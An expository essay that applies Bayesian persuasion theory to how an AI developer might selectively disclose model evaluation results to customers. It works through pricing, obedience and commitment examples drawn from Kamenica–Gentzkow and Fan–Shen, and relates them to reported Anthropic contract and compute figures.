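# Selective disclosure of AI evaluation results to many customers: what Bayesian persuasion predicts

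## The developer's private results and the idea of Bayesian persuasion

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing people through information. A sender decides what a receiver will learn about some fact, and the receiver then makes a choice that affects both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and draws correct conclusions from whatever information arrives. The name comes from Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that the sender can often gain even when the receiver reasons this well.

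AI developers are in the sender's position. A company that builds a large AI model evaluates its capabilities, failure rates and safety before selling access, and customers see only some of the results. Outside testers don't fully make up for this, since Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what such testers can publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The developer also sets the price, so it might earn more by telling different customers different parts of what it knows, provided that customers who understand the situation still act on what they hear. With a single customer and a fixed price, the theory is simple enough to work through by hand.

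### One model, one customer, a price of 60

Suppose a firm is considering buying access to a new model to process insurance claims. Access is worth 100 to the firm if the model can do the work and nothing if it can't. The developer has run the tests and knows whether it can. What the evaluation results reveal about the model's worth is called its quality, usually written q. The firm knows only that such models are good with probability 0.3. This is its prior, the belief it holds before hearing from the developer. The price is 60, and serving the firm costs the developer nothing.

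If the developer publishes nothing, the firm expects the model to be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is half the price, so it doesn't buy. If the developer publishes everything, the firm buys whenever the model is good, and the developer earns 0.3 × 60 = 18 on average.

The developer can do better by only partly revealing its results. Suppose it announces a rule before it knows them. If the model turns out good, the developer will send the message "buy". If the model turns out bad, the developer will send "buy" with probability 2/7 and "do not buy" otherwise. Economists use the term "signalling scheme" for a rule that sets the probability of each message given each possible result.

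Suppose there are a hundred models, thirty good and seventy bad. The developer recommends all thirty good models and 2/7 of the bad ones, which is twenty. Thirty of the fifty recommended models are good, so a firm that receives "buy" has a posterior (the belief it holds after the message) of 30/50 = 0.6. Access is then worth 60 to the firm on average, which is exactly the price, so it is just willing to buy. Sales now happen half the time, and the developer earns 0.5 × 60 = 30.

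| What the developer does | Chance of a sale | Developer's average revenue | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discloses everything | 0.3 | 18 | 12 |
| Recommends good models and 1/4 of bad ones | 0.475 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Recommends good models and 2/7 of bad ones | 0.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Recommends good models and 3/10 of bad ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, at 3/10, a recommended model is good with probability of about 0.588 and worth 58.8, a little less than the price, so the firm ignores every recommendation, including the ones for good models. Revenue therefore rises steadily up to 2/7 and then drops sharply. A developer unsure of what the firm would gain from a good model should choose a value somewhat below 2/7. At 1/4, it gives up only 1.5 of its 30 in revenue. At exactly 2/7 the firm is indifferent, and the calculation assumes, as Kamenica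 and Gentzkow do, that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.

The firm knows the rule and knows that four in ten recommended models are bad, so nobody has deceived it. It buys because the odds justify the price. But with full disclosure it would have gained 12 on average, and that entire gain now goes to the developer.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same structure. A prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses, which forensic tests) and must report its full outcome. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. If it points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, the judge convicts 60 percent of the time, even though the judge knows how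 the prosecutor designed it. The developer reaches only 50 percent because the firm acts at a belief of 0.6, while the judge convicts at 0.5.

### How many bad models the developer can recommend

The 2/7 is a special case of a general limit. Write p for the chance that the model is good, v for what a good model is worth to the customer, c for the price, and x for the share of bad models that the developer recommends along with all the good ones. After "buy", the model is good with probability p / (p + (1 − p)x). The customer buys if v times that probability is at least c. Rearranging gives

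x ≤ p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1).

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, state the limit in this form, capped at 1, for a repeated trading game, and note that a buyer who follows Bayes's rule stops buying entirely above it. The first factor, the odds that the model is good, is 3/7 in the example. The second, the customer's profit on a good model for each unit of money it pays, is 2/3, so the limit is 2/7. If the price rises to 90, the second factor drops to 1/9, and the developer can pass off only one bad model in 21 as good. The cap matters when pv is at least c, since the customer would then buy without hearing anything and the developer has no reason to send a message.

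No scheme can beat 30, because the customer can always refuse and so never pays more on average than it gets. A model that is worth 100 three times in ten delivers at most 30 on average.

That shortcut depends on the example being simple, but Kamenica and Gentzkow have a more general method. It starts from a graph of the developer's revenue against the customer's belief that the model is good. In this example, revenue is zero until the belief reaches 0.6, where it jumps to 60. A signalling scheme splits the prior into several posteriors, which must average back to the prior because a customer who reasons correctly can't expect the signal to raise their belief on average. (Here the posteriors are 0.6 and 0, each arising half the time, and they average to 0.3.) Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes's rule imposes no other restriction, so for any split that averages to the prior, there is a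 signalling scheme that produces it.

For a split into two beliefs, the developer's average revenue is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The line for full disclosure joins belief 0 to belief 1 and has height 18 at 0.3. The line from belief 0 to belief 0.6, the lowest belief at which the customer buys, is steeper and has height 30 at 0.3. No line joining two points on the graph is higher there.

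Real evaluation results come in degrees, so suppose instead that the model's worth to the firm is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, with the price still at 60. The average worth is 50, so the firm won't buy if the developer discloses nothing. With full disclosure, the firm buys 40 percent of the time, for an average revenue of 24. The developer does best by recommending every model worth more than 20. Recommended models are then worth 60 on average, so the firm buys 80 percent of the time and average revenue is 48. Models worth between 20 and 60 get the same recommendation as better ones, and the developer advises against buying only those worth less than 20.

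Kamenica and Gentzkow derive this pattern for a firm that faces one consumer and can't control the price. A consumer who turns the product down is sure it isn't for them, one who buys is only just willing to, and the firm takes all the consumer surplus. Their example is a car salesman who tells some buyers frankly that a car won't suit them and gains credibility with the rest.

### Why two messages are enough

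A developer could send a much more detailed message than "buy" or "do not buy", such as a long technical report or a letter grade. With one customer who has two choices, the added detail earns the developer nothing extra.

Suppose the developer grades its model A, B or C, and the firm's belief that the model is good becomes 0.9 after an A, 0.65 after a B and 0.05 after a C. The firm needs a belief of 0.6 to buy, so it buys after an A or a B. If the developer replaces both grades with the single message "buy", the firm's belief after that message is an average of 0.9 and 0.65, weighted by how often each grade occurs. That average is above 0.6, so the firm still buys in the same cases. Any set of messages that lead to the same action can be merged this way, which is how Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that one message per action suffices. In this example, the firm is also more confident after "buy"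 than it has to be, so the developer could recommend a few more bad models.

Each message is now a recommendation, and the remaining requirement is that the customer wants to follow it. Fan and Shen (2024) call this requirement obedience in *Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism with Signaling*, which studies a seller who privately knows an item's quality and offers it at a single price to several possible buyers. Whether the message is "buy" or "do not buy", the customer must do at least as well by following it as by doing the opposite.

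In the 0.3/100/60 example, the first half just holds, because a firm that follows the recommendation to buy breaks even on average. Its expected gain from good models is 0.3 × 40 = 12, and its expected loss from recommended bad ones is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The second half holds easily, because a firm that hears "do not buy" knows the model is worthless.

The second half of obedience, that a firm told "do not buy" won't buy, doesn't always hold. If the price is 20 and the developer recommends only one in three good models and no bad ones, a model that gets "do not buy" is still worth about 22 on average, so the firm buys it anyway. A developer with one customer would have no reason to use such a scheme. But a developer that can serve only a few of its customers has to turn some of them away from good models, and this condition then becomes an obstacle.

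### A rule the developer can't go back on

The developer in the example announced its scheme before it knew the results and then stuck to it. This is the commitment assumption. Without it, a developer that learned its model was bad would always send "buy", because "buy" brings in 60 and "do not buy" brings in nothing. The firm would realize this, ignore the message, and decide not to buy based on its prior of 0.3. The developer therefore wants to be bound by its scheme, because the firm will follow a "buy" recommendation only if the developer sometimes withholds it.

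Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong but argue that it is less restrictive than it looks. Some senders inevitably learn everything but still bind themselves to a disclosure rule, such as a school with a coarse grading policy or an agency that scores hospitals by a set procedure. Others commit through their choice of test. Medical researchers register a trial before they enrol anyone, and a software maker hands out a limited trial version whose results the customer sees directly.

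An AI developer could do something similar by naming a benchmark and a pass mark in advance and publishing the result whatever it is. To carry out the scheme above, it would choose a test easy enough that 2/7 of bad models pass along with every good one. The developer would persuade customers through its choice of test, without making any false statements.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows what information the sender has gathered, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender can't fake it. An AI developer may be unable to credibly offer a customer even one of these. The calculation is still useful because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as under any other form of communication. So at a price of 60, the developer can earn at most 30 by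 talking to the customer, however believable its claims are.

### Customers who can check and customers who are locked in

So far the firm has been what Fan and Shen call an ex-interim rational customer, which buys if the model is worth the price on average, given what the customer has been told. They also describe a more demanding ex-post rational customer, which buys only if the model is worth the price at its true quality.

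If the firm can run the model on its own insurance claims for as long as it likes before paying, it will test the model after hearing "buy" and reject it if it is one of the twenty bad ones. Sales then fall back to 30 percent and revenue to 18, the same as under full disclosure. The developer earned the extra 12 only because the customer could not test the model before buying it or back out afterwards.

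Fan and Shen describe the two types as having different levels of rationality, which is slightly misleading because the same firm, with the same analysts, can be either type depending on the contract it signs. In *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, Krähmer and Strausz (2014) study a European Union directive that gives consumers two weeks to withdraw from an online purchase and get a full refund. They argue that this right is equivalent to requiring that the buyer never end up with a loss after learning what the good is really worth. Without it, the contract binds the buyer even if the good turns out to be worth less than the price. So a customer who can leave at no cost is the same type as one who can test thoroughly before paying, while a customer who signs a long contract based on expectations is ex-interim rational.

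AI developers sell on both sorts of terms. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing describes contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice. Roughly 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use. These customers are close to ex-post rational, but not fully, because a firm that leaves after a disappointing month has still paid for that month and for connecting the model to its systems.

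Anthropic has also been trying to move enterprise customers into multi-year deals that they can't cancel, offering lower rates in return for fixed minimum spending. Herrera and Kahn attribute this to the company's huge commitments to buy computing power. In the theory, though, a customer who accepts the discount gives up the option to leave, which would have protected it from an optimistic recommendation.

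The 30 that the developer earns from such a customer depends on a rule it can't go back on and a price fixed at 60. We have to drop both assumptions, because outsiders may be unable to confirm that a developer kept to its rule, and a developer that sets its own price could charge 30, sell every time, and earn the same 30 without disclosing anything.

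## One customer: why disclosure adds no revenue once the developer sets the price

In the insurance example, charging 30 and disclosing nothing earns the developer as much as charging 60 with the best signalling scheme. The same is true of the best scheme at any price c between 30 and 100. The developer can recommend all the good models and at most a share 3/7 × (100/c − 1) of the bad ones, so the highest chance of a sale is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 × (100/c − 1) = 30/c. Multiplying by the price c gives expected revenue of 30.

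| Price | Share of bad models recommended | Chance of a sale | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | all | 1 | 30 |
| 40 | 9/14 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 60 | 2/7 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 75 | 1/7 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 100 | none | 0.3 | 30 |

The rows run from telling the customer nothing, at the top, to telling it everything, at the bottom. As the developer's recommendations become more informative, it can charge more, but it loses just enough sales to cancel the gain. Persuasion raises revenue a lot if the developer has to charge 60, perhaps because a reseller has already advertised that price, but not at all if it can cut the price to 30.

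### Fan and Shen's model

Fan and Shen prove a general version of this result. A seller has one item, and only the seller can observe its quality q. Everyone knows G(q), the probability that quality is at most q. The item is worth v(q) to the buyer, where v is never negative and rises with quality. The price is now p, and v⁻¹(p) is the quality at which the item is worth exactly p.

The seller chooses a price p and a signalling scheme π(q), the probability of sending "buy" when the quality is q. Its average revenue is p × E[π(q)], where E averages over all possible qualities. We want to know whether the best combination of price and scheme earns more than the best price alone.

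This analysis assumes that the customer has no private information, so the developer knows exactly what its model is worth to the customer at each level of quality. Real customers know things about their own needs that the developer doesn't. *The Value of Public Information in Monopoly* (Ottaviani and Prat, 2000) gives conditions under which a monopolist facing such a customer never loses by committing to publish what it knows.

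The developer also posts a single price, which must be the same for every message and every quality. Fan and Shen's description is a little confusing on the second point. In their timeline, the seller observes the quality and then sets the price, but their revenue formulas hold the price fixed while averaging over all qualities. It is easiest to think of a developer that sets its price before it has the evaluation results. If it set the price afterwards, the customer could learn something about the results from the price.

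### A customer who can check

An ex-post rational customer buys only if v(q) is at least p, so obedience determines the whole signalling scheme. The developer can't send "buy" for a model worth less than the price, because the customer would reject it. It also can't send "do not buy" for a model worth more than the price, because the customer would buy it anyway. π(q) must therefore be 0 below v⁻¹(p) and 1 above it.

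A sale then happens with probability 1 − G(v⁻¹(p)), and the developer picks the price that maximizes

p × [1 − G(v⁻¹(p))].

This is Fan and Shen's Theorem 1. Without messages, the customer checks the model and buys in the same cases, so the developer faces the same formula and chooses the same price. Fan and Shen state in Proposition 3 that revenue is equal with and without messages.

The proposition is true only if the customer can learn the quality without the developer's help, by testing the model first or by returning it for a refund. Some customers may need proof but be unable to get it themselves. A small hospital, for example, might have no staff to run tests and a rule against buying software that might not be worth the price. If the developer says nothing, the hospital will pay no more than the worst possible model is worth. Publishing the results would let the developer charge more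 and still sell its better models, so disclosure would be valuable. Fan and Shen's calculation of revenue without messages excludes this customer because it assumes that the buyer acts on the true quality.

### A customer who buys on expectations

An ex-interim rational customer follows a "buy" recommendation if the recommended models are worth at least the price on average. In symbols, E[π(q) × (v(q) − p)] must be at least zero. Moving the price to one side gives

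p × E[π(q)] ≤ E[π(q) × v(q)] ≤ E[v(q)].

The left-hand term is the developer's revenue, the middle term is the worth of the models the customer buys, and the right-hand term is the worth of all models, including those the developer advises against. The second inequality holds because no model has negative worth. Revenue therefore can't exceed E[v(q)], which is Fan and Shen's Proposition 4.

The developer can reach this cap without disclosing anything. It charges E[v(q)], which the customer is just willing to pay, so every model sells. Formally, the developer sends "buy" at every quality. The second half of obedience holds automatically because the developer never sends "do not buy". Theorem 2 states this result, and Proposition 5 combines it with the result for customers who check to show that designing information adds no revenue when there is one buyer of either type.

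The chain of inequalities also shows two ways a signalling scheme can lose money. The first inequality is strict when the customer gets more than it pays for, and the second is strict when the developer leaves unsold some models that the customer would have valued. The second kind of loss occurred in the earlier example, where a model's worth was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. At a price of 60, the developer recommended every model worth more than 20 and earned 48. It would earn 50 by charging 50 and disclosing nothing. The difference of 2 is the worth of the unsold models, which made up a fifth of the total and were worth 10 each on average. The insurance example produced a tie because its unsold models were worth nothing.

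For this customer, the cap would hold even if the developer could charge a different price after each message, because the customer could still refuse any price above the value it expected to get.

It also means that the developer earns nothing from its private knowledge here. A developer that had never tested its model, and knew only the distribution the customer knows, would charge the same price and make the same revenue. If testing is expensive, the developer that skipped it would make more profit.

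### What early commitment is worth

The two types of customer are worth very different amounts to the developer. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and v(q) = q, so a model of quality 0.7 is worth 0.7.

With a customer who checks, a price of p leads to a sale with probability 1 − p. Revenue is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the price is 0.5. With a customer who buys on expectations, the best price is also 0.5, but every model sells because the customer commits before finding out what it has bought. Revenue doubles to 0.5 without any disclosure.

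Of the total worth of 0.5, the developer gets only half from the customer who checks. That customer keeps 0.125, because the models it buys are worth 0.75 on average and it pays 0.5. The remaining 0.125 goes to nobody, because the customer turns down models that are worth something but less than the price. A developer that could charge exactly q for a model of quality q would collect the full 0.5 even from a customer who checks, so the 0.25 depends on the single posted price. (In the insurance example, a single price is enough. The developer can charge 100, sell only the good models and earn 30 from either type of customer.)

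A developer should therefore be willing to offer a discount for early commitment. Suppose the customer can either test the model and then decide whether to pay 0.5, or sign a binding contract before testing. Testing first gives the customer an average gain of 0.125, so it will accept the contract at any price up to 0.375. At 0.375 the developer earns 50 percent more than it would from a customer who tests first, despite the 25 percent discount. The customer is no worse off, because it can now use mediocre models that it would have rejected at 0.5. A developer without competitors could also raise the price for customers who test first, which would make the binding contract more attractive.

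This calculation goes beyond Fan and Shen's paper, but it gives a reason for the discounts that Anthropic offers to customers who commit to a fixed minimum spend. Herrera and Kahn report that the company had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations as of June 2026, meaning contracted sales of services it has not yet delivered. That equals about four months of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026.

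### When serving the customer costs something

Fan and Shen's seller maximizes revenue, so it gains as much from selling a poor model as from selling an excellent one. But an AI developer pays for computing power whenever a customer uses its model. If we add this cost to the uniform example, the result no longer holds for customers who buy on expectations. The calculations below extend Fan and Shen's model and aren't among their results.

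Suppose serving the customer costs 0.3. If the developer discloses nothing and charges 0.5, it makes a profit of 0.2. But three models in ten are worth less to the customer than they cost to run. The developer earns more by recommending only models of quality 0.3 or more. These are worth 0.65 on average, so it can charge 0.65. It then sells 70 percent of the time and makes 0.35 on each sale, for an average profit of 0.245. A customer told to buy is willing to pay 0.65, and a customer told not to buy expects the model to be worth only 0.15 and stays away, so both obedience conditions hold.

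No other scheme can yield more than 0.245, because that is the total gain from trade. It is the average of q − 0.3 over all models, counting a model as zero if it is worth less than it costs to run.

If the serving cost k is at most 0.5, the developer earns 0.5 − k without disclosure and (1 − k)²/2 with the best scheme. The difference, k²/2, is what it would have lost by running models worth less than their serving cost. If k is above 0.5, the developer can profit only by telling the customer something.

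| Cost of serving the customer | Profit with no disclosure | Price under the best scheme | Profit under the best scheme | Gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.245 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

*Discriminatory Information Disclosure* (Li and Shi, 2013) has an example close to the table's row for a cost of 0.5. The seller's cost is also 1/2 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but the buyer starts with a private hint about that value. A buyer with the less favourable hint learns only whether the value is above or below the cost, and pays 3/4 to buy. A buyer with the more favourable hint pays a fee in advance, learns the exact value and can then buy at cost. The seller takes the entire gain from trade, which is 1/8,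 matching the 0.125 in the table.

Costs matter here only when they sometimes exceed what the model is worth. *Lemonade from Lemons* (2023) studies a seller who posts a price, under many assumptions about what the buyer and seller each know, and assumes that the cost never exceeds the buyer's value. In that model, the outcome is the same whether both sides know the value or neither does. With a cost of 0.3 and values that start at 0, the two cases differ. If both sides knew the quality, the developer could charge each model's full value, refuse to sell those worth less than 0.3, and earn 0.245, compared with 0.2 if neither side knew.

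The result still holds for customers who check. If a model costs 0.3 to run, the developer's best price for such a customer is again 0.65. The developer sells 35 percent of the time and earns 0.1225 on average, with or without messages. The customer already rejects every model worth less than the price, and so never buys one worth less than it costs to run.

A serving cost also breaks the tie in the insurance example. If serving the firm costs 10, the five rows of the first table yield profits of 20, 22.5, 25, 26 and 27. The developer earns the most in the last row, where it charges 100 and discloses everything, because it avoids the cost of running models that can't do the work.

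But the extra 0.045 in the uniform example depends on commitment, which the developer didn't need when it sold every model at the average price. Without commitment, the developer would recommend every model, because it makes 0.35 on any sale at a price of 0.65. The customer would then refuse to buy.

The size of the gain in practice depends on the cost of serving customers, which excludes training because that cost is the same whether or not another customer buys. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens (the units of text its models process) in the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of its $16.28 billion revenue. If the serving cost were 15 percent of the no-disclosure price of 0.5, or about 0.07, disclosure would raise profit by less than 1 percent. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports a much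 higher 58 percent of revenue for the third quarter, but that covers all of the company's computing. If all of it were a serving cost, k would be 0.29 and the gain about 20 percent. The lower figure is the relevant one because it covers only serving, so in this example serving costs alone give Anthropic little reason to disclose. These estimates also assume a uniform distribution, under which many models are worth almost nothing. If poor models were rarer, the gain would be even smaller.

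The customer's own costs have the same effect. A firm has to connect the model to its systems and train its staff, and a model that makes serious errors can do more harm than good. Fan and Shen rule out a net loss to the customer by assuming that v(q) is never negative. Suppose that serving the customer costs the developer nothing, but the customer must spend 0.3 to set the model up. With no disclosure, the customer will pay at most 0.2, so the developer earns 0.2. If the developer recommends only models of quality 0.3 or more, the customer will pay 0.35 and buy 70 percent of the time, so the developer earns 0.245. These are the same two profits as before, so even a developer whose models are cheap to run can gain by warning customers away from bad ones.

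## Several customers who can check quality: why recommendations for scarce access are not followed

A single customer who can check quality buys in the same cases with or without the developer's messages, so the messages do neither good nor harm. Fan and Shen's Theorem 3 states that when several such customers compete for one item, no signalling scheme with a single posted price is obedient for all of them.

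Suppose a developer will license its claims-processing model to only one insurer, and two are interested. A model of quality q is worth q to the large insurer and 0.8q to the small one, which has fewer claims to process. Quality is again equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the price is 0.5. Both insurers can test the model before paying, so the large one wants the licence whenever quality is at least 0.5, and the small one whenever it is at least 0.625.

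If the quality turns out to be 0.9, the licence is worth 0.9 to the large insurer and 0.72 to the small one. The developer has one licence, so it can send "buy" to only one of them. If it picks the large insurer, the small one receives "do not buy", but it knows from its own tests that it would gain 0.22 by buying, so it tries to buy anyway. If the developer picks the small insurer, the large one has even more reason to disobey, since it would gain 0.4.

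### Where the conditions collide

In Fan and Shen's notation, v_i(q) is what the item is worth to buyer i, and π(q, s_i) is the probability that the seller tells buyer i to buy when the quality is q. The quality at which buyer i is just willing to pay the price p is v_i⁻¹(p), which we can call the buyer's cutoff. Proposition 6 applies the two conditions from the one-buyer case to each buyer separately. A scheme is obedient for ex-post rational buyers if and only if, for every buyer i:

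- π(q, s_i) = 0 whenever q is below v_i⁻¹(p), and
- π(q, s_i) = 1 whenever q is above v_i⁻¹(p).

Having only one item adds a constraint that links the buyers. At every quality, the probabilities of recommending the item to each of them can sum to at most 1:

π(q, s_1) + π(q, s_2) + … + π(q, s_n) ≤ 1.

At a quality of 0.9, the insurers follow their recommendations only if each is told to buy with probability 1, so the two probabilities sum to 2. Tossing a coin to choose between them doesn't help, because each insurer would then be told "do not buy" half the time and would disobey each time.

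### Prices at which the recommendations still work

Fan and Shen's proof assumes that at least two buyers have cutoffs within the range of possible qualities. Whether they do depends on the price. At a price of 0.9, the small insurer never wants the licence, since even a perfect model is worth only 0.8 to it. The developer can send "buy" to the large insurer when quality is at least 0.9 and "do not buy" when it is lower, and always send "do not buy" to the small insurer. Both insurers will obey.

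The theorem therefore needs a qualification that Fan and Shen don't give. Obedience is possible at a given price if and only if at most one customer would ever buy at that price. This is because every customer's value rises with the same q, so any two customers who would each buy some models both want the best ones.

How much this matters to a developer that insists on customers following its recommendations depends on how similar those customers are. In the table, the large insurer's value stays at q while the small insurer's varies.

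| Small insurer's value | Lowest price at which both obey | Best revenue if both must obey | Best revenue if they needn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4q | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6q | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.8q | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row the theorem has no effect, because the developer would charge 0.5 anyway and the small insurer would never pay that. In the last row the insurers are identical, and the only prices at which both follow their recommendations are so high that the licence almost never sells.

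The result also depends on customers agreeing about which models are better. Suppose q instead measures where a model falls between slow and accurate (0) and fast and careless (1). One insurer values a model at q and the other values it at 1 − q. At a price of 0.6, no model appeals to both, so the developer can recommend each model to the insurer it suits, and both will follow the recommendations. Fan and Shen rule this out by assuming that every customer's value for a model rises with its quality.

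### Disobedience costs the developer nothing

The last column of the table is the same in every row because the licence sells whenever at least one insurer wants it, whatever the messages were. At a price of 0.5, it sells half the time, so revenue averages 0.25. If the small insurer ignores "do not buy" and buys the licence first, the developer still collects 0.5.

The developer loses control over who gets the licence, but this doesn't reduce its revenue. The large insurer bears the loss. If both insurers try to buy and each succeeds half the time, the small insurer gets some models that would have been worth more to the large one. This lowers the licence's average worth by about 0.03, from the 0.375 it would deliver if the large insurer always got it.

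Fan and Shen don't say what happens when two buyers try to buy the same item, and the answer affects whether disobedience is possible. In *Signaling in Posted Price Auctions* (Castiglioni, Romano and colleagues, 2022), the seller also has one item and private information about it, but the buyers arrive in a fixed order. Each buyer accepts or declines for good, and the sale ends when one accepts. If the large insurer comes first and buys, the small insurer has no chance to disobey.

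A queue also lets the developer give every insurer honest advice. The developer can tell each insurer whether the licence is worth the price to that insurer, and let the order of arrival decide who gets it. At a quality of 0.9, the developer would tell both to buy, and the one that arrived too late would lose nothing by trying. Fan and Shen's scheme can't do this because it has one message for each possible outcome: the large insurer gets the licence, the small one does, or nobody does. No message tells both to buy. "Do not buy" can therefore mean either that the licence isn't worth the price or that the developer has promised it to somebody else, and a customer who can check quality will see which is true.

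### Selling by invitation only

Fan and Shen's own solution is to bar buyers from purchasing the item unless the seller recommends it. The second obedience condition then disappears, since a buyer who hears "do not buy" has no choice. The first condition remains, so the seller still must not recommend the item to anyone for whom it is worth less than the price.

Theorem 4 gives an optimal scheme under this rule. The seller finds the buyer with the lowest cutoff, the one willing to pay the price for the widest range of qualities, and tells that buyer to buy whenever the quality is above the cutoff. Below it, nobody would buy. The best revenue is

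max over p of p × [1 − G(min_i v_i⁻¹(p))],

where G(q) is again the probability that quality is at most q. In the example, the large insurer always has the lower cutoff, so the best price is again 0.5, for revenue of 0.25.

Many other schemes earn the developer the same amount. At a price of 0.5, when quality is above 0.625, the developer can invite either insurer or choose by lottery. It could reward a loyal customer or keep the model away from a competitor without earning less, but only if the model is good enough that the favoured customer wants it.

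The formula implies, though Fan and Shen don't draw this out, that the developer does best by picking the single most profitable customer and ignoring the rest. At any given price, the licence sells exactly when the customer with the lowest cutoff wants it, so the developer earns what it would earn from that customer alone. Adding a hundred more insurers that value the model at 0.8q would leave the developer's earnings at 0.25.

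Many sales bar uninvited buyers. *Selling an Item through Persuasion* (Fan and Shen, 2024), a companion paper about a seller who can set a different price for each buyer, treats this as the normal rule, noting that a buyer can't force the seller to sell. Obedience in that paper means only that a buyer agrees to buy when asked, so the impossibility does not arise.

Which rule applies depends on how the developer sells. If the developer has to sign each licence, customers can buy only by invitation, so Theorem 4 fits. Theorem 3 fits better if the developer sells through a public sign-up page with a listed price, because anyone who pays can buy, including customers whom the developer has privately advised against buying.

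### The chance that somebody buys

To find out whether messages help, Fan and Shen compare Theorem 4 with a seller who posts a price and sends no messages. Their formula for that seller's best revenue is

max over p of p × [1 − G(v_1⁻¹(p)) × G(v_2⁻¹(p)) × … × G(v_n⁻¹(p))].

Each factor is the probability that one buyer doesn't want the item. Their product is the probability that no buyer wants it only if the buyers' decisions are independent, but here the decisions all depend on the same q.

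Suppose two customers both value the item at its quality, q, and the price is 0.5. Each wants it half the time, so the formula gives a sale probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But they want it in exactly the same cases, when q is above 0.5, so the true probability of a sale is 0.5, even with a thousand such customers.

The error grows with the number of customers. The next table applies the published formula to customers who all value the item at q.

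| Number of customers | Best price by the published formula | Revenue by the published formula | Correct best revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Revenue can't exceed the item's average worth of 0.5, yet the formula gives more than that with four customers.

The correct probability that nobody buys is G(min_i v_i⁻¹(p)), because nobody buys when quality is below the lowest customer cutoff. Statisticians call quantities that all rise with one underlying variable comonotonic. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) notes that such quantities have the largest joint distribution function that their individual distributions allow. *Value at risk and the diversification dogma* (2016) states that, for two such quantities, the probability that both fall below given levels is the smaller of the two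 separate probabilities. The product of those probabilities is never larger, so Fan and Shen's formula can only overstate sales.

Multiplying would be right if each customer's value depended on something separate. If one insurer handles car accidents and the other handles crop damage, a model's performance on one set of claims might be unrelated to its performance on the other, and the chance of a sale at 0.5 would be 0.75. Most real cases probably lie in between, since a customer's results depend partly on the model's general ability and partly on the customer's own data. The model in Castiglioni and colleagues has both elements, since buyers draw their valuations independently but each valuation also depends on a shared state that only the seller knows. The seller can multiply there once the signals are fixed, but must then average over the states and signals.

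The correction, which isn't in Fan and Shen's paper, changes the comparison they set out to make. Put side by side, their two formulas imply that a seller with two identical buyers earns 0.38 by staying silent and only 0.25 by sending messages and barring uninvited purchases. That would be odd, because the bar doesn't lose the seller any sales. With the right probability, the silent seller's revenue is

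max over p of p × [1 − G(min_i v_i⁻¹(p))],

which is identical to the revenue in Theorem 4. So the one-customer result carries over: when customers can check quality for themselves, a developer with one item and one posted price earns the same with messages as without them, however many customers it has.

### Scarcity and access to AI models

The one-item constraint made obedience impossible, but it usually doesn't apply to AI. A developer can sell access to the same model to both insurers. At a price of 0.5 and a quality of 0.9, it sends "buy" to both, and both obey. If quality is 0.55, it sends "buy" only to the large insurer, and the small one has no reason to disobey because the model is worth only 0.44 to it, which is below the price. Each customer gets the recommendation it would get if it were the only customer.

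*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes a general setting in which a sender faces many receivers, each with two possible actions, and can recommend an action to any subset of them. Each receiver's payoff depends only on its own action and the facts. If a recommendation is worth following on its own terms, the receiver therefore does best by following it, even if all the others ignore theirs. The two insurers bidding for one licence don't meet this payoff condition, because if one buys the licence, the other can't.

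If the developer can serve k customers rather than one, the probabilities at each quality can sum to k instead of 1, and obedience is possible only if the price is high enough that no more than k customers would ever buy. Suppose an early preview has room for three customers and ten are interested, with values of 0.1q, 0.2q and so on up to q. If the developer can turn away uninvited customers, its best price is about 0.45, which brings in about 0.67. But six of the ten would pay 0.45 for the best models, so three of them would get a "do not buy" that they know to be bad advice. To have every recommendation followed, the developer would have to charge at least 0.7, and its revenue would fall to about 0.45.

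In this example, demand exceeds capacity only when the model is good. If quality is 0.5, only two customers would pay 0.45, and the developer can serve both. So the customers who won't follow the developer's advice are the ones it turned away from its best models. A price that rose with quality would avoid this, but the developer has posted a single price in advance.

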